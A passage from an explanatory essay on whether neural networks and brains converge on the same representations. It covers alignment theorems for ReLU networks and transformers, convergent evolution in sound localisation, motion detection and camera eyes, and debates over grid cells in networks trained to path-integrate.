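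The theorem's further conditions fail only for *non-generic* weights, which take up no volume in the space of possible weights, just as a line takes up no area on a sheet of paper. Weights drawn at random from a smooth distribution would have zero probability of being among them. But training does not draw weights at random, and it could in principle steer networks towards these exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason to expect this, though they leave the question open. Qian and Pehlevan found that training does favour some solutions over others in their recurrent networks.

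Minimality is a stronger requirement than "generic" suggests. For ReLU networks, the proof that minimality is typical applies only within regions of weight space that contain at least one minimal network, and some regions contain none. For example, if a unit's weighted sum is well below zero for every input, small changes to the weights will not switch it on, so networks with such a dead unit take up volume in weight space.

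*Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) gives some idea of how common such problems are. A hidden symmetry is a way of changing a network's weights without changing its function, other than by reordering or rescaling its units. Among networks of depth 4, the share that probably had no hidden symmetries was 25 per cent at width 5, 48 per cent at width 10 and 66 per cent at width 15. At depth 6, the shares were only 1, 3 and 5 per cent. In these tiny networks, hidden symmetries seemed to become rarer with width but more common with depth, and the zippering theorem is most interesting for deep networks.

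### How errors grow on the way back

The zippering theorem has a soft version too. It needs the assumption that any small change to a layer's parameters makes a noticeable difference to its output. Each step back then multiplies the error by at most some constant $L$. If $e$ is the error at the last layer $s$, the share of units that match at an earlier ReLU layer $r$ is at least

$$1-\frac{e^2\prod_{\ell=r}^{s-1}L_\ell^2}{(1-\theta)^2\,d_r},$$

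provided the error stays small enough along the way.

Suppose every layer has 100 units, $e$ is 0.1, $L$ is 2 at every step, and a match requires a score of 0.9. The theorem then guarantees that 96 per cent of the units match one layer back, 84 per cent two layers back, and 36 per cent three layers back. It guarantees nothing four layers back. With a smaller $L$ the guarantee would extend further back, but nobody has worked out realistic values.

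### The saw-tooth pattern

The name "zippering" comes from Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*. They trained several copies of a network based on AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the training pictures. The training was contrastive, which roughly means it rewarded a network for representing altered versions of one picture similarly and different pictures differently. The units used the softplus function, with added noise to make them more like neurons.

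Linear regression could predict one network's sums from another's very well at every layer. In the intermediate layers, the predictions became much worse after the units applied the softplus, then improved again at the next layer's sums. The scores form a saw-tooth when plotted layer by layer.

Yamins and Nayebi treat the pattern as a sign that the networks really use their nonlinear units, and offer the zippering theorem to explain why the networks repeatedly become similar again. The pattern also counts against full strong alignment. If every unit had a partner with the same sum, the two would still be equal after the softplus, and the scores would not drop. Noise can't fully explain the drop, because Thobani and colleagues predicted the activity much better by undoing the softplus, mixing the sums linearly and then applying the softplus again. We would expect this improvement if the networks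 hold much the same information but divide it differently among their units.

A more direct test supports the same conclusion. Soft matching pairs individual units almost one to one, while allowing the two networks to have different numbers of them. It predicted activity worse than linear regression, both between networks that differed only in their random seeds and between animals. The animal data were recordings from six brain areas across 31 mice and brain scans of people looking at photographs.

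The animal results are weak evidence against strong alignment. Electrodes record only some of a mouse's neurons, so they may miss a neuron's counterpart, and each point in a human brain scan averages over many cells. Neither limitation applies to the artificial networks, whose units Thobani and colleagues could measure completely. Even networks with the same architecture, training objective and pictures fell well short of a one-to-one match.

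Other work that both papers cite has found single units with similar preferences across networks and brains more often than chance would allow. Thobani and colleagues suspect an intermediate case, in which small groups of units match as groups but units mix freely within each group. If so, Yamins and Nayebi go too far in calling the search for the right way to compare brains and models "a bit moot". Their theorems imply that loose and strict comparisons agree if tasks are hard and networks minimal, but the two kinds of comparison disagreed on these networks.

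### What can match in a transformer

A transformer's residual stream doesn't need privileged axes. Suppose we replace the first two numbers in the stream, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$. If every part of the network that reads the stream undoes the change, and every part that writes to it makes the same change, the network's output stays the same. This also holds for any other mixing of the whole stream that loses no information. Two transformers can therefore be perfectly weakly aligned in the residual stream even if none of their numbers there match.

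The proof assumes an idealised transformer that allows any such mixing. It shows that the task does not force the numbers in the stream to line up, though a detail of a real design or training method still might. It also suggests that linear regression was the right tool for finding belief states in the residual stream, since a search through the individual numbers could have missed them.

Yamins and Nayebi find that other parts of a transformer can have counterparts that match one to one. The hidden units in the part that handles each position separately behave much like those of an ordinary network, including the kinks in their responses. Attention heads can match as wholes. A head's attention pattern comes from comparing two lists of numbers, called queries and keys, and mixing the queries in any reversible way leaves the pattern unchanged if the keys are adjusted to compensate. The numbers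 inside a head therefore have no fixed identity, but the attention pattern and the head's output do. Yamins and Nayebi think Chaitanya Kapoor and colleagues failed to find privileged axes in image transformers because they looked in the residual stream.

Weak alignment can still pass backwards through the stream from one block to the previous one, but again only under extra conditions. Many transformers normalise the stream before each part processes it, which discards some information. Yamins and Nayebi construct two blocks whose outputs match exactly even though no linear mixture relates their inputs.

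### A match that only a codebook can reveal

A related theorem, from *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026), makes no assumption about layers or kinks. It is about agents that see only part of their surroundings and have to bet on what will happen if they take certain actions. An agent's *regret* is how far its success rate falls short of the best possible rate, as a fraction of that rate.

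Suppose an event has an 80 per cent chance of happening after one history of observations and a 20 per cent chance after another, and the agent meets the two histories equally often. An agent that remembers which history it saw can win 80 per cent of its bets. If its memory is in the same state after both, it must bet the same way after both, and it will win only half the time however it bets. Its regret is $1-0.5/0.8$, or 37.5 per cent. An agent with very low regret must therefore distinguish between nearly all the histories that call for confident and opposite bets.

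If two agents have vanishing regret on the same bets, and each distinguishes only the histories that the bets require it to, then both must sort histories into the same groups. One can therefore translate either agent's memory into the other's. Nayebi also requires the set of bets to be rich enough to expose every relevant difference, because no such theorem can show that an agent must remember something the bets don't test.

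But the translation might be arbitrarily complicated. If one agent labels four groups of histories 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the other labels them 3, 1, 4 and 2, a codebook with four entries translates perfectly, but no linear rule does. Marr's decimal and binary numerals also translate perfectly into each other, yet he treated them as different representations. So Nayebi's theorem shows that the agents retain the same information, but not that they represent it in the same way. Yamins and Nayebi derive a linear or unit-by-unit match only by assuming much more about how the networks work.

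### Whether convergence is inevitable

The zippering theorem assumes that the two networks' final layers match linearly, which good scores on the same task do not guarantee. Suppose network A scores "cat" above "dog" by margins of 1, 2 and 3 on three photographs, while network B does so by 1, 5 and 6. Both label all three as cats, but multiplying all of A's margins by one constant and adding another constant cannot produce B's margins.

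*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves, for the class of models it covers, that two models can assign almost the same probabilities and still have dissimilar representations. Closeness here is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is standard in machine learning. Such models can come arbitrarily close to the best possible score and still have representations with nothing in common. The paper also reports networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, that performed about equally well but had dissimilar representations.

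The same paper also offers some support for convergence. It defines a stricter measure of closeness that does imply a linear match, and in its experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer on that measure and had more similar representations. The guarantee in Theorem 1 gets weaker as networks get wider, but this is consistent with the experiments because the guarantee only sets a minimum. The ratio $m/d$ therefore does not explain why the wide networks were alike.

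Nobody knows what that ratio is for large networks. Yamins and Nayebi guess that it is often moderate or high, partly because language models keep improving as they are made larger, which suggests that the extra units are useful. But $m$ depends on the acceptable error. A larger model's lower error is evidence that more units help to reach that lower error, but it is little evidence of how many units the smaller model needed to reach its own error. Yamins and Nayebi suggest measuring the ratio by removing units or by retraining networks with narrower layers.

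These theorems are harder to apply to brains. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution favours minimal brains because they save energy. But an animal also has to survive the loss of some cells, which favours spare capacity, and a circuit that serves several purposes will have units that are unnecessary in a network trained for only one of them. A brain also has no final layer of labels to compare with a network's, so it isn't clear where the backwards argument would begin. Finally, the proofs compare networks whose units apply the same kind of nonlinear rule, because that rule gives each unit its recognisable kink or curve. The similarity they establish therefore depends on a shared architecture as well as a shared task.

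## What comparisons between animal nervous systems show

In their theorems, Yamins and Nayebi compare networks whose units all work the same way. Animal nervous systems all use neurons, but their circuits vary a great deal, and distant lineages have often had to solve the same problem. To learn much about convergence from such a comparison, biologists need to know what a good solution requires and whether the animals' common ancestor already had one. Few cases meet both conditions, and the best studied is the use of two ears to locate a sound.

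### Locating a sound

A sound from the right reaches the right ear first. If it comes from directly to the side of a round head of radius $a$, the wave has to travel a further distance $a$ to reach the middle of the head and then a quarter of the way round it to the left ear. The delay is therefore

$$\Delta t=\frac{a+\frac{\pi}{2}a}{c},$$

where $c$, the speed of sound, is about 343 metres per second. A human head has a radius of about 8.75 cm, which gives a delay of 656 microseconds (millionths of a second). A gerbil's head, with a radius of about 1.5 cm, gives only 112. Moving the source one degree away from straight ahead changes the delay by about 9 microseconds for the human and 1.5 for the gerbil, although a single nerve impulse lasts around 1,000.

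In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a circuit that could measure small differences in when a sound reaches each ear. A fibre from the left ear enters a row of cells at the left end, and a fibre from the right ear enters at the right end. Each cell fires only if signals from both ears reach it together. Suppose there are five cells and a signal takes 50 microseconds to get from one to the next. When the sound is straight ahead, the signals meet at the middle cell. When the sound reaches the right ear 200 microseconds earlier, the right ear's signal travels the whole row and meets the left ear's signal at the leftmost cell. The position of the active cell encodes the direction of the sound.

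Jeffress had no physiological evidence for this, but Pillow cites his proposal as a success for starting with the problem. Forty years later, Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi found such delay lines in the barn owl's brainstem, where fibres from the two ears enter a group of cells from opposite sides.

Small mammals turned out to be different. In the early 2000s, David McAlpine, Benedikt Grothe and their colleagues found that many cells in guinea pigs and gerbils respond best to time differences between the ears that are larger than the animal's head can produce. The cells are broadly tuned and form two populations with opposite preferences, one on each side of the brain. The brain could locate a sound by comparing how strongly the two populations fire. The source of the delay seems to differ too. When experimenters blocked a precisely timed inhibitory signal in gerbils, the cells' preferred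 time differences moved towards zero, which suggests that fibre length did not set them.

A cell can be informative even if it prefers a time difference that never occurs, because a cell is most informative on the slope of its response curve, where its firing rate changes fastest. Suppose each cell's firing rate varies with the time difference as a cosine that peaks at 100 impulses per second, and the sound is a 500 Hz tone, which repeats every 2,000 microseconds. If the time difference changes from 0 to 50 microseconds, a cell that prefers 0 slows down from 100 to 99.4, which is too little to notice. A cell that prefers 250 speeds up from 85 to 90, and one that prefers −250 slows down from 85 to 79.

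The barn owl locates prey using much higher frequencies. A 5,000 Hz tone repeats every 200 microseconds, so the same change of 50 microseconds halves the firing of a cell that fires most when a sound reaches both ears at once. The owl's cells therefore don't need to be tuned to time differences outside the range its head produces. Two populations of cells would also work badly for the owl, because their firing would rise and fall more than once over that range, and the same pair of rates could correspond to several directions.

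### Deriving the difference between species

Nicol Harper and McAlpine made this argument precise in *Optimal neural population coding of an auditory spatial cue* (2004). They assumed that a population of noisy neurons should encode the time differences an animal naturally encounters as accurately as possible, and calculated which time differences the neurons should prefer. The best arrangement for small heads or low frequencies tends towards two groups of neurons with preferences outside the natural range, while for large heads or high frequencies it is an even spread within that range. For humans, the best arrangement changes from two groups to an even spread at about 400 Hz, where the largest time difference a human head produces is about a quarter of a cycle.

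The theory fits both the owl and the small mammals, but Harper and McAlpine already knew about these animals when they proposed it. Their prediction that one species should use different codes at different frequencies is a better test. Harper, Scott and colleagues (2015), in *The neural code for auditory space depends on sound frequency*, compared this prediction with recordings from macaques, cats, guinea pigs, gerbils and kangaroo rats, and found the predicted kind of change. Comparing frequencies within a species controls well for ancestry, because both codes occur in the same animal. However, the theory's inventors ran this test themselves, and nobody has made the equivalent recordings in people.

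Chickens are a problem for the theory. Owls and gerbils use different sound frequencies, but one is a bird and the other a mammal, so either difference could explain why their codes differ. A chicken has a small head and hears mostly low frequencies, like a small mammal, but is more closely related to the owl. Christine Köppl and Carr reported in 2008 that chickens have an owl-like map of time differences, except perhaps at the lowest frequencies. Air passages connect a bird's ears inside its skull and may enlarge the time differences, which could explain part of the mismatch with the theory. Otherwise, chickens seem to have inherited a bird's code even where the theory favours a mammal's.

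The ancestors of birds and mammals acquired eardrums separately, so their circuits for comparing the two ears probably also have separate origins, even if they grew out of older parts of the brainstem. Owls and gerbils share a problem and a basic operation, comparing the timing of signals from the two ears, but they use different representations. If Harper and McAlpine are right, the same rule relates the representation to head size and sound frequency in both animals, and it predicts that animals with different heads will have different representations. This is stronger support for explaining nervous systems by their constraints than a resemblance would be, because common ancestry can explain a resemblance but not why the code should change with frequency. However, the five mammals and two birds studied represent only two separate origins, and the chicken is evidence against the rule in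 birds.

### Detecting motion

A photoreceptor responds to a bright spot in the same way whichever direction the spot is moving, so the brain has to work out the direction by comparing photoreceptors. In 1956 Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt proposed a way of doing this, based on how a beetle turned as it walked on a spherical maze. If $A$ and $B$ are the signals from two neighbouring points and $\tau$ is a short delay, the detector's output is

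$$R(t)=A(t-\tau)\,B(t)-A(t)\,B(t-\tau).$$

Suppose that a spot takes exactly $\tau$ to move from one point to the other, and that a bright spot counts as 1 and a dark one as −1.

| What happens | First product | Second product | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bright spot moves from A to B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A bright spot moves from B to A | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Both points light up together | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A bright spot at A, then a dark one at B | −1 | 0 | −1 |

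The last row predicts that a pattern will seem to move backwards if it switches between bright and dark as it moves. People see this illusion, and flies turn as if they saw it too. In a real circuit the delay is spread out over time, so the output is greatest at one speed and falls off for slower and faster motion.

According to *How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion* (Borst, Haag and Mauss, 2019), any circuit that detects direction needs inputs from at least two places, a different delay for each, and a nonlinear step that combines them. A weighted sum of the inputs can't distinguish directions on average, because each point receives the same light whichever way a spot of light moves. Since every such circuit needs these three ingredients, finding them in both flies and mammals confirms that both detect direction, but it is hardly evidence that they have converged on anything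 further.

Several algorithms contain all three. In 1965 Horace Barlow and William Levick proposed one for the rabbit's retina in which the delayed signal vetoes the other signal instead of multiplying it. Researchers who study primates often use the motion energy model, which adds or subtracts the signals and then squares the results. Writing $A'$ and $B'$ for the delayed signals, it compares the energy for the two directions:

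$$\big[(A'+B)^2+(A-B')^2\big]-\big[(A'-B)^2+(A+B')^2\big]=4\,(A'B-AB').$$

The right side is four times the output of Hassenstein and Reichardt's detector. *Nonlinear circuits for naturalistic visual motion estimation* (Fitzgerald and Clark, 2015) points out that this makes the two models computationally equivalent, though they take different steps. An experimenter who measures only the final output cannot tell which model an animal uses.

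### The circuits in flies and mammals

For decades, the standard view was that flies and mammals used different algorithms to detect the direction of motion. Flies were thought to strengthen a cell's response to motion in its preferred direction, as in the multiplying detector, and mammals to suppress the response to motion in the opposite direction, as in Barlow and Levick's detector. Experiments on fruit flies have since weakened this contrast. The first neurons in the fly's visual pathway that respond to direction are the T4 cells, which detect brightening, and the T5 cells, which detect darkening. When researchers silence both types, flies lose every response to motion that has been tested.

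Jürgen Haag and colleagues used a telescope to stimulate individual points of the fly's eye in sequence. On one side of a T4 cell's field of view, an earlier signal strengthened the response to a later one, while on the other side it weakened the response. So the cell combines both algorithms, and in simulations only the combination was as selective as the real cells. The strengthening appeared in measurements of calcium but has not appeared in electrical recordings. It may arise only when a change in voltage lets calcium into the cell.

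*Visual Circuits for Direction Selectivity* (Mauss, Vlasits and colleagues, 2017) compares the circuits that detect the direction of motion in flies and mammals. Both process brightening and darkening in separate channels, and both combine strengthening with suppression, at least under some conditions. But they produce the delay differently. In the fly, slow and fast cell types connect to different parts of the T4 or T5 cell. In mammals, most of the delay seems to arise inside a single cell, the starburst amacrine cell, whose branches spread out from its centre like spokes. When a spot moves outwards along a branch, signals that start near the centre reach the tip at the same time as signals that start later and nearer the tip, so they add up. The tip then inhibits output cells that prefer the opposite direction.

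The fly's wiring also differs from Hassenstein and Reichardt's diagram, in which each detector computes both directions and subtracts one from the other. T4 and T5 cells compute each direction once. They excite large cells that prefer that direction and excite go-between cells that inhibit large cells with the opposite preference. When Mauss and colleagues silenced some of these go-betweens, the large cells no longer distinguished other patterns of motion from the uniform motion a fly sees when it turns.

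Natural scenes may explain some features that flies share with vertebrates. In nature, bright and dark areas are not mirror images of each other, and relationships among three points carry information about motion that simple detectors miss because they respond only to pairs. Fitzgerald and Clark tuned five models to estimate the speed of moving photographs as accurately as possible, without fitting them to any animal's behaviour. Processing brightening and darkening separately improved the estimates. Four of the five models also roughly predicted how flies turn when they see artificial patterns that contain only three-point relationships, which a standard detector would not respond to. According to *Asymmetric ON-OFF processing of visual motion cancels variability* (Chen, Mandel and colleagues, 2019), animals in more than one phylum use both pairs and triplets to see motion. Using triplets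 is a better candidate for convergence than delaying and comparing, because an animal could detect motion without triplets.

### Separate origins or a common one

The lineages of flies and mice separated about 550 million years ago. The Max Planck Society's *Surprising similarity in fly and mouse motion vision* leaves open whether their common ancestor already had the circuit or each lineage acquired it separately. In the same statement, Alexander Borst assumes that the circuit is the best neurons can do, using the fewest cells and the least energy, but the statement includes no supporting calculation. Mauss and colleagues attribute the similarities to convergence and the differences to each lineage's history. The different sources of delay suggest that at least this step arose twice, though the separate channels for brightening and darkening could be older.

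*The vertebrate retina* reports signs of starburst cells in all vertebrates, so mammals almost certainly inherited the cell type. But *New twists in the evolution of retinal direction selectivity* (Yoshimatsu and Baden, 2024) discusses evidence that zebrafish starburst cells are not strongly selective for motion, even though fish have output cells that respond to direction. Vertebrates may therefore have had starburst cells before they used them to compute direction.

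Mice and rabbits differ in where excitatory inputs connect to the starburst cell. In rabbits the inputs cover the whole length of each branch, but in mice they leave out the outer part. The same moving object produces a faster image on the rabbit's larger retina, and one set of simulations suggested that each arrangement suits the speeds that the animal's eye receives. This would resemble Harper and McAlpine's proposal about head size. *Two mechanisms for direction selectivity* reports the rabbit's arrangement in macaques, which also have larger eyes than mice, but in its models the differences in wiring had little effect on how well the cells detected direction. Rabbits are more closely related to mice than to macaques, so the simplest history is that the common ancestor of all three had the rabbit's arrangement and it changed once, in the mouse's lineage, which could easily have had a cause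 other than eye size.

Finding the same solution in two lineages doesn't establish that it is the only one. If a problem has two good solutions and each lineage has a 90 per cent chance of reaching the first, two independent lineages will match 82 per cent of the time, and ten will all match about 35 per cent of the time. Adding more mammals to a comparison with flies doesn't help if the mammals all inherited their circuit from the same ancestor. A mismatch is more informative, because a single one shows that a second solution exists, provided the two animals face the same problem.

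### Camera eyes

The camera eye, in which a lens focuses an image on a retina, is a famous case of convergence. Vertebrates have one, and so do octopuses and squid. Gavriouchkina, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system* that the last common ancestor of the two groups had no eye that could form an image, so the shared optics must have arisen separately. The squid's lens also contains a class of proteins found only in cephalopods (octopuses, squid and their relatives).

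Behind the lens, octopus and vertebrate eyes are wired differently. *The Eye of the Common Octopus (Octopus vulgaris)* describes how an octopus's photoreceptors point towards the light and send their fibres straight to the brain's optic lobes. In vertebrates the photoreceptors point away from the light, which passes through several layers of cells to reach them, and some of those cells begin to process the image before it leaves the eye. Santiago Ramón y Cajal noticed a century ago that the outer part of the squid's optic lobe resembles the inner part of a vertebrate's retina, and called it the "deep retina". Gavriouchkina and colleagues found four cell types in the squid's retina but 26 cell populations in its adult optic lobe, which fits the idea that the squid does this early processing in the optic lobe instead. But they measured which genes each cell uses, not what it computes, so it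 remains unknown whether the two systems share an algorithm.

Eyes whose optics evolved separately may still have inherited other parts from a common ancestor. The gene Pax6 helps to start eye development in many animals, and it can make flies grow extra eyes in the wrong places. *Genetic mechanisms involved in the evolution of the cephalopod camera eye* credits the discovery of such genes with changing the view that animal eyes are a simple case of convergence. But the gene's role varies, and *The Pax gene family* finds it much less obvious in the retinas of cephalopods than in those of other animals. More than 60 per cent of the genes active in an octopus's eye have counterparts active in vertebrate eyes. This is weak evidence for an inherited eye, because even distant relatives share many genes in any organ. Gavriouchkina and colleagues suggest that the common ancestor may have had two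 types of photoreceptor and two populations of neurons. If so, some of the cells behind the lens may have been inherited, even though the lens itself evolved separately.

The case also looks less impressive when we include animals without camera eyes. The nautilus, a relative of the octopus, has a pinhole eye with no lens, and flies have compound eyes. A pinhole must be small to give a sharp image, but a small pinhole lets in little light, so an animal that needs both detail and brightness does better with a lens. Physics allows few good ways to get both, but getting both is a much narrower problem than seeing.

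## Networks trained on a task and compared with brains

Biologists can compare only the animal lineages that exist, and many of these inherited the same parts from a common ancestor. Artificial networks share no ancestors with animals, so researchers can use them to test whether a task by itself leads to the brain's solution. They train a network on something an animal has to do, without using brain recordings, and then check how well the network's internal activity predicts the animal's brain activity, usually by linear regression.

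*What is the Relationship Between Biological Brains & AI?*, a one-page summary from MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, takes similar representations in brains and AI systems, despite their very different hardware, as support for Marr's view that the problem matters more than the hardware. It takes different representations as a hint that the hardware may matter too.

### Sparse coding and edges

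In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field tried to explain why so many cells in V1 respond to edges. They trained a one-layer model on small patches of natural photographs to describe each patch accurately while using little activity. In simplified form, training minimises

$$E=\sum_{\text{pixels}}\Big(I-\sum_i a_i\phi_i\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_i|a_i|.$$

Here $I$ is the patch, each $\phi_i$ is a feature (itself a small picture), $a_i$ is the activity of the unit that adds this feature to the description, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly activity is penalized. The feature vectors all have the same length, because otherwise the model could reduce activity just by making the features brighter.

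Suppose a patch of 8 by 8 pixels is bright on the left (+1) and dark on the right (−1). If each feature is a single pixel, describing the patch takes 64 units with an activity of 1 each, for a total of 64. If one feature is a matching edge, with +1/8 at every pixel on the left and −1/8 at every pixel on the right, a single unit with an activity of 8 describes the patch just as accurately. Photographs are full of edges because objects have outlines, so edge features greatly reduce the total activity needed to describe them. They would not reduce it on average for patches of random noise. Most edges are short, and a feature with stripes across the whole patch would need other features to cancel it where there is no edge. The features that Olshausen and Field obtained were therefore small and oriented, much like the patterns that V1 cells prefer.

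The penalty also gives individual units a special status. Suppose two units carried the sum and the difference of two edge features, each divided by $\sqrt2$. They would hold the same information, but the penalty for the patch above would be about 11.3 instead of 8. The penalty on activity therefore creates privileged axes, which in Yamins and Nayebi's theorems come from the kinks in the units' responses.

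Physiologists had known about edge cells for decades, so this explained a familiar fact. It isn't the only explanation, because networks trained to label photographs develop edge-like filters too. Cao and Yamins report that an early layer of such a network predicts V1 responses substantially better than Olshausen and Field's model does, and better than the standard formula for edge filters. They take this to mean that V1 also has to supply later stages with what they need to recognise objects. The presence of edge filters alone could not have supported that conclusion, since both objectives produce them.

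### Predicting the higher visual areas

Daniel Yamins and colleagues applied the method to higher visual areas in 2014. They recorded from V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), two areas that help monkeys recognise objects, while macaques looked at 5,760 pictures of 64 objects. Each object appeared at various positions, sizes and angles against unrelated backgrounds, which made its category hard to infer from the pixels. The team then searched thousands of convolutional networks for ones that categorised objects well. The top layer of the best network accounted for about half of the variance in IT responses that was not noise, and an intermediate layer did about as well for V4. Networks that categorised objects better also tended to predict IT responses better.

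One control used "ideal observers", models that are given each object's true category or other attributes instead of working them out from the image. These solve the task perfectly but predict IT much less well. IT activity must therefore reflect more than these categories and attributes, and a network that has to get from pixels to categories captures some of the rest. Cao and Yamins add that networks trained on categories predict neurons as well as or better than models fitted directly to the recordings, and that their mistakes largely match those of people and monkeys. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, cite a 2019 result in which a network predicted responses to new kinds of images much better than traditional models did.

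Cao and Yamins defend these models with a version of the no-miracles argument, which philosophers of science use to defend scientific theories. They say it would take a miracle for a false theory to make many difficult and accurate predictions. The network was never trained on data from neurons, yet it predicts how neurons respond to thousands of new pictures. That would be an extraordinary coincidence unless the network and the brain had something relevant in common. Cao and Yamins think the two systems share constraints, because both have to recognise objects and do so through a series of layers.

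The argument depends on the prediction being difficult, because if many unrelated networks can make it, its success needs no special explanation. A successful prediction also doesn't identify what the two systems share, which could be the task, the layers or just the look of natural scenes. Colaço and colleagues describe an experiment by Sexton and Love that casts doubt on the layers as the shared feature. Sexton and Love translated recorded brain activity into network activity and checked whether the network could still categorise. Even activity from early visual areas worked only when fed into a late layer, although the usual matching of layers to areas implies that it belongs in an early one.

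### The right task and the wrong ones

Nancy Kanwisher, Meenakshi Khosla and Katharina Dobs argued in 2023 that networks can help explain why a brain has some feature if the feature appears in networks trained on the task thought to explain it but not in networks trained on other tasks. People, for example, have particular trouble recognising upside-down faces. Networks trained to identify faces have similar trouble, while networks trained to categorise objects have little. Networks trained to distinguish car models have trouble with upside-down cars. This suggests that the effect comes from learning fine distinctions among things that are usually upright, and doesn't require a mechanism specific to faces.

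Comparing a network with a brain also requires estimating how likely the resemblance would be without the proposed constraint. Edge filters appear in networks trained on several different tasks, so finding them in both a network and a brain is not evidence that any one task explains the resemblance.

### Grid cells in networks trained to navigate

The most disputed test of this kind involves grid cells. Animals can track their position by adding up their own movements, which is called path integration, and grid cells seem to help. In one experiment, removing a receptor from part of the brain in mice disrupted their grid cells but left other spatial cells intact, and the mice got worse at path integration. If animals have grid cells because they need to do path integration, networks that learn path integration should develop them too.

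Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, reported that a network trained to track an animal's position developed units resembling the brain's grid cells. The network had 100 recurrent units, received the animal's speed and direction, and had to output its coordinates. The training objective also penalised large input and output weights and high activity. Some units came to fire at regularly spaced places, others near a wall or in bands. The wall units appeared first, as similar cells do in young rats. But the lattices formed by the regularly spaced firing places had few repeats and followed the shape of the arena. They were usually rectangular in a square arena, where real grid cells fire in a roughly hexagonal pattern. Cueva and Wei suggested that rats raised entirely in a square box might develop square lattices too.

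The same year, Andrea Banino and colleagues found grid-like units in a larger navigating network trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units. In later analyses, the network's supposed grids scored no better than smoothed random noise.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), then trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the architecture, the learning rule and how the network had to report its position in a simulated arena 2.2 metres wide. According to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), nearly 90 per cent learned the task to within 10 centimetres, but only about 10 per cent of those contained even one unit with a high grid score. Even this share is an overestimate, because the search concentrated on settings that had produced grids before and some units with high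 scores are not really grids.

The result depended on the training target:

| What the network had to output | Grid-like units? |
|---|---|
| Coordinates, or distance and angle | No |
| Simulated place cells, each with one smooth bump of activity | No |
| The same, with a surrounding dip of a carefully chosen size | Yes, in many networks |
| The same, with varied widths and several bumps per cell | No |

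Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is at particular places. The areas where real place cells fire vary in width, one cell often has several of them, and firing does not dip around them. The training target that produced grid patterns was therefore among the less realistic ones. Networks trained on the varied targets tracked their position just as accurately without developing grid patterns.

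### How the target produces the lattice

A single bump contains no preferred spacing, but a bump with a dip does. Subtract from a narrow bump another that is twice as wide and a quarter as high. If $k$ measures how closely packed a pattern of stripes is, the strength of each pattern in the result is proportional to

$$e^{-k^2/2}-e^{-2k^2}.$$

This is 0 at $k=0$, rises to 0.47 near $k=0.96$ and falls to 0.14 by $k=2$. Training therefore favours activity that repeats about every 6.5 bump widths. Without the subtraction, only the first term remains, and it is largest at $k=0$, which means no repetition. If both bumps are equally high, the second term is four times as large and the strongest component is also at $k=0$. Schaeffer and colleagues found that several earlier papers described bumps of equal height, but their code made the wide bump lower, and only the code's version reliably gave grids.

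The hexagons form because activity is not allowed to be negative. Three sets of stripes at 60 degrees to one another add up to a hexagonal lattice with peaks of 3 and troughs of −1.5, so adding 1.5 everywhere makes it nonnegative. Two sets at right angles add up to a square lattice with peaks of 2 and troughs of −2, which has to be raised by 2 even though its signal is weaker.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues developed much of this theory in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*. They replied to the criticism in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022), arguing that grids emerge robustly when, and only when, the theory predicts them. That would answer the complaint that grids are fragile, but not that the target is unrealistic. Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute that grids are robust. Among 1,086 networks within the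 range where the theory allows grids, just one scored better than the standard recipe, and two copies of it with different random starting points scored poorly. They continued the argument in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), and in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023) they concluded that the brain's grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

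### The current account of grid cells

Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, find more agreement than the exchange suggests. They argue that path integration is necessary to explain grid cells but must be combined with other constraints, and that each constraint accounts for a different fact.

Real grid cells come in a few groups called modules. Cells in a module share the same lattice, shifted by different amounts but not rotated. In a corridor with 60 positions, a code with one cell per position needs 60 cells. Three modules, modelled as rings of 3, 4 and 5 cells, need only 12. The active cell in each ring moves on by one whenever the animal takes a step, which produces a different combination of active cells at each of the 60 positions. Updating the code is easy because every ring follows the same rule everywhere.

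A system that only had to encode position would gain nothing by doing this. None of the cells in the ring of 3 can distinguish the first position from the fourth, whereas cells with unrelated spacings would resolve one another's ambiguities. Consistent with this, models that encode position without path integration often produce place cells. When they do produce hexagonal patterns, these have two orientations 30 degrees apart, and adding path integration aligns them.

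Most of these models still produce only one module. Reading a position from several modules requires detecting a combination of active cells, which a weighted sum can't do. Several modules emerge only if the objective stops rewarding the network for separating positions that are already easy to tell apart. Dorrell and Whittington know of two models that derive several modules this way, their own and one by Schaeffer and colleagues. Both use an objective that Dorrell and Whittington had proposed, so little independent work supports the consensus on this last step.

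Even where a network's grid cells fire in the same lattice pattern as the brain's, the two seem to use different algorithms. In the brain, some cells fire only when the animal is at a lattice point *and* heading in a certain direction. They appear to pass activity to the next grid cell, which fits the measured connections. Standard recurrent networks instead use band-like cells to track position along separate directions, and the grid cells form as a by-product. Such a network can still integrate its path without its grid cells, whereas mice with disrupted grid cells get worse at path integration.

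A prediction score can miss this. Networks of this kind have few grid cells and only one module, yet one report found that they predicted activity in the relevant part of a mouse's brain nearly as well as other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues were puzzled by this result, and found that networks whose activity varied in more independent ways had higher published scores. Such networks give the regression more independent signals to combine, which could raise the score without any closer resemblance to the brain, though they consider their evidence preliminary.

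### A test across brain regions

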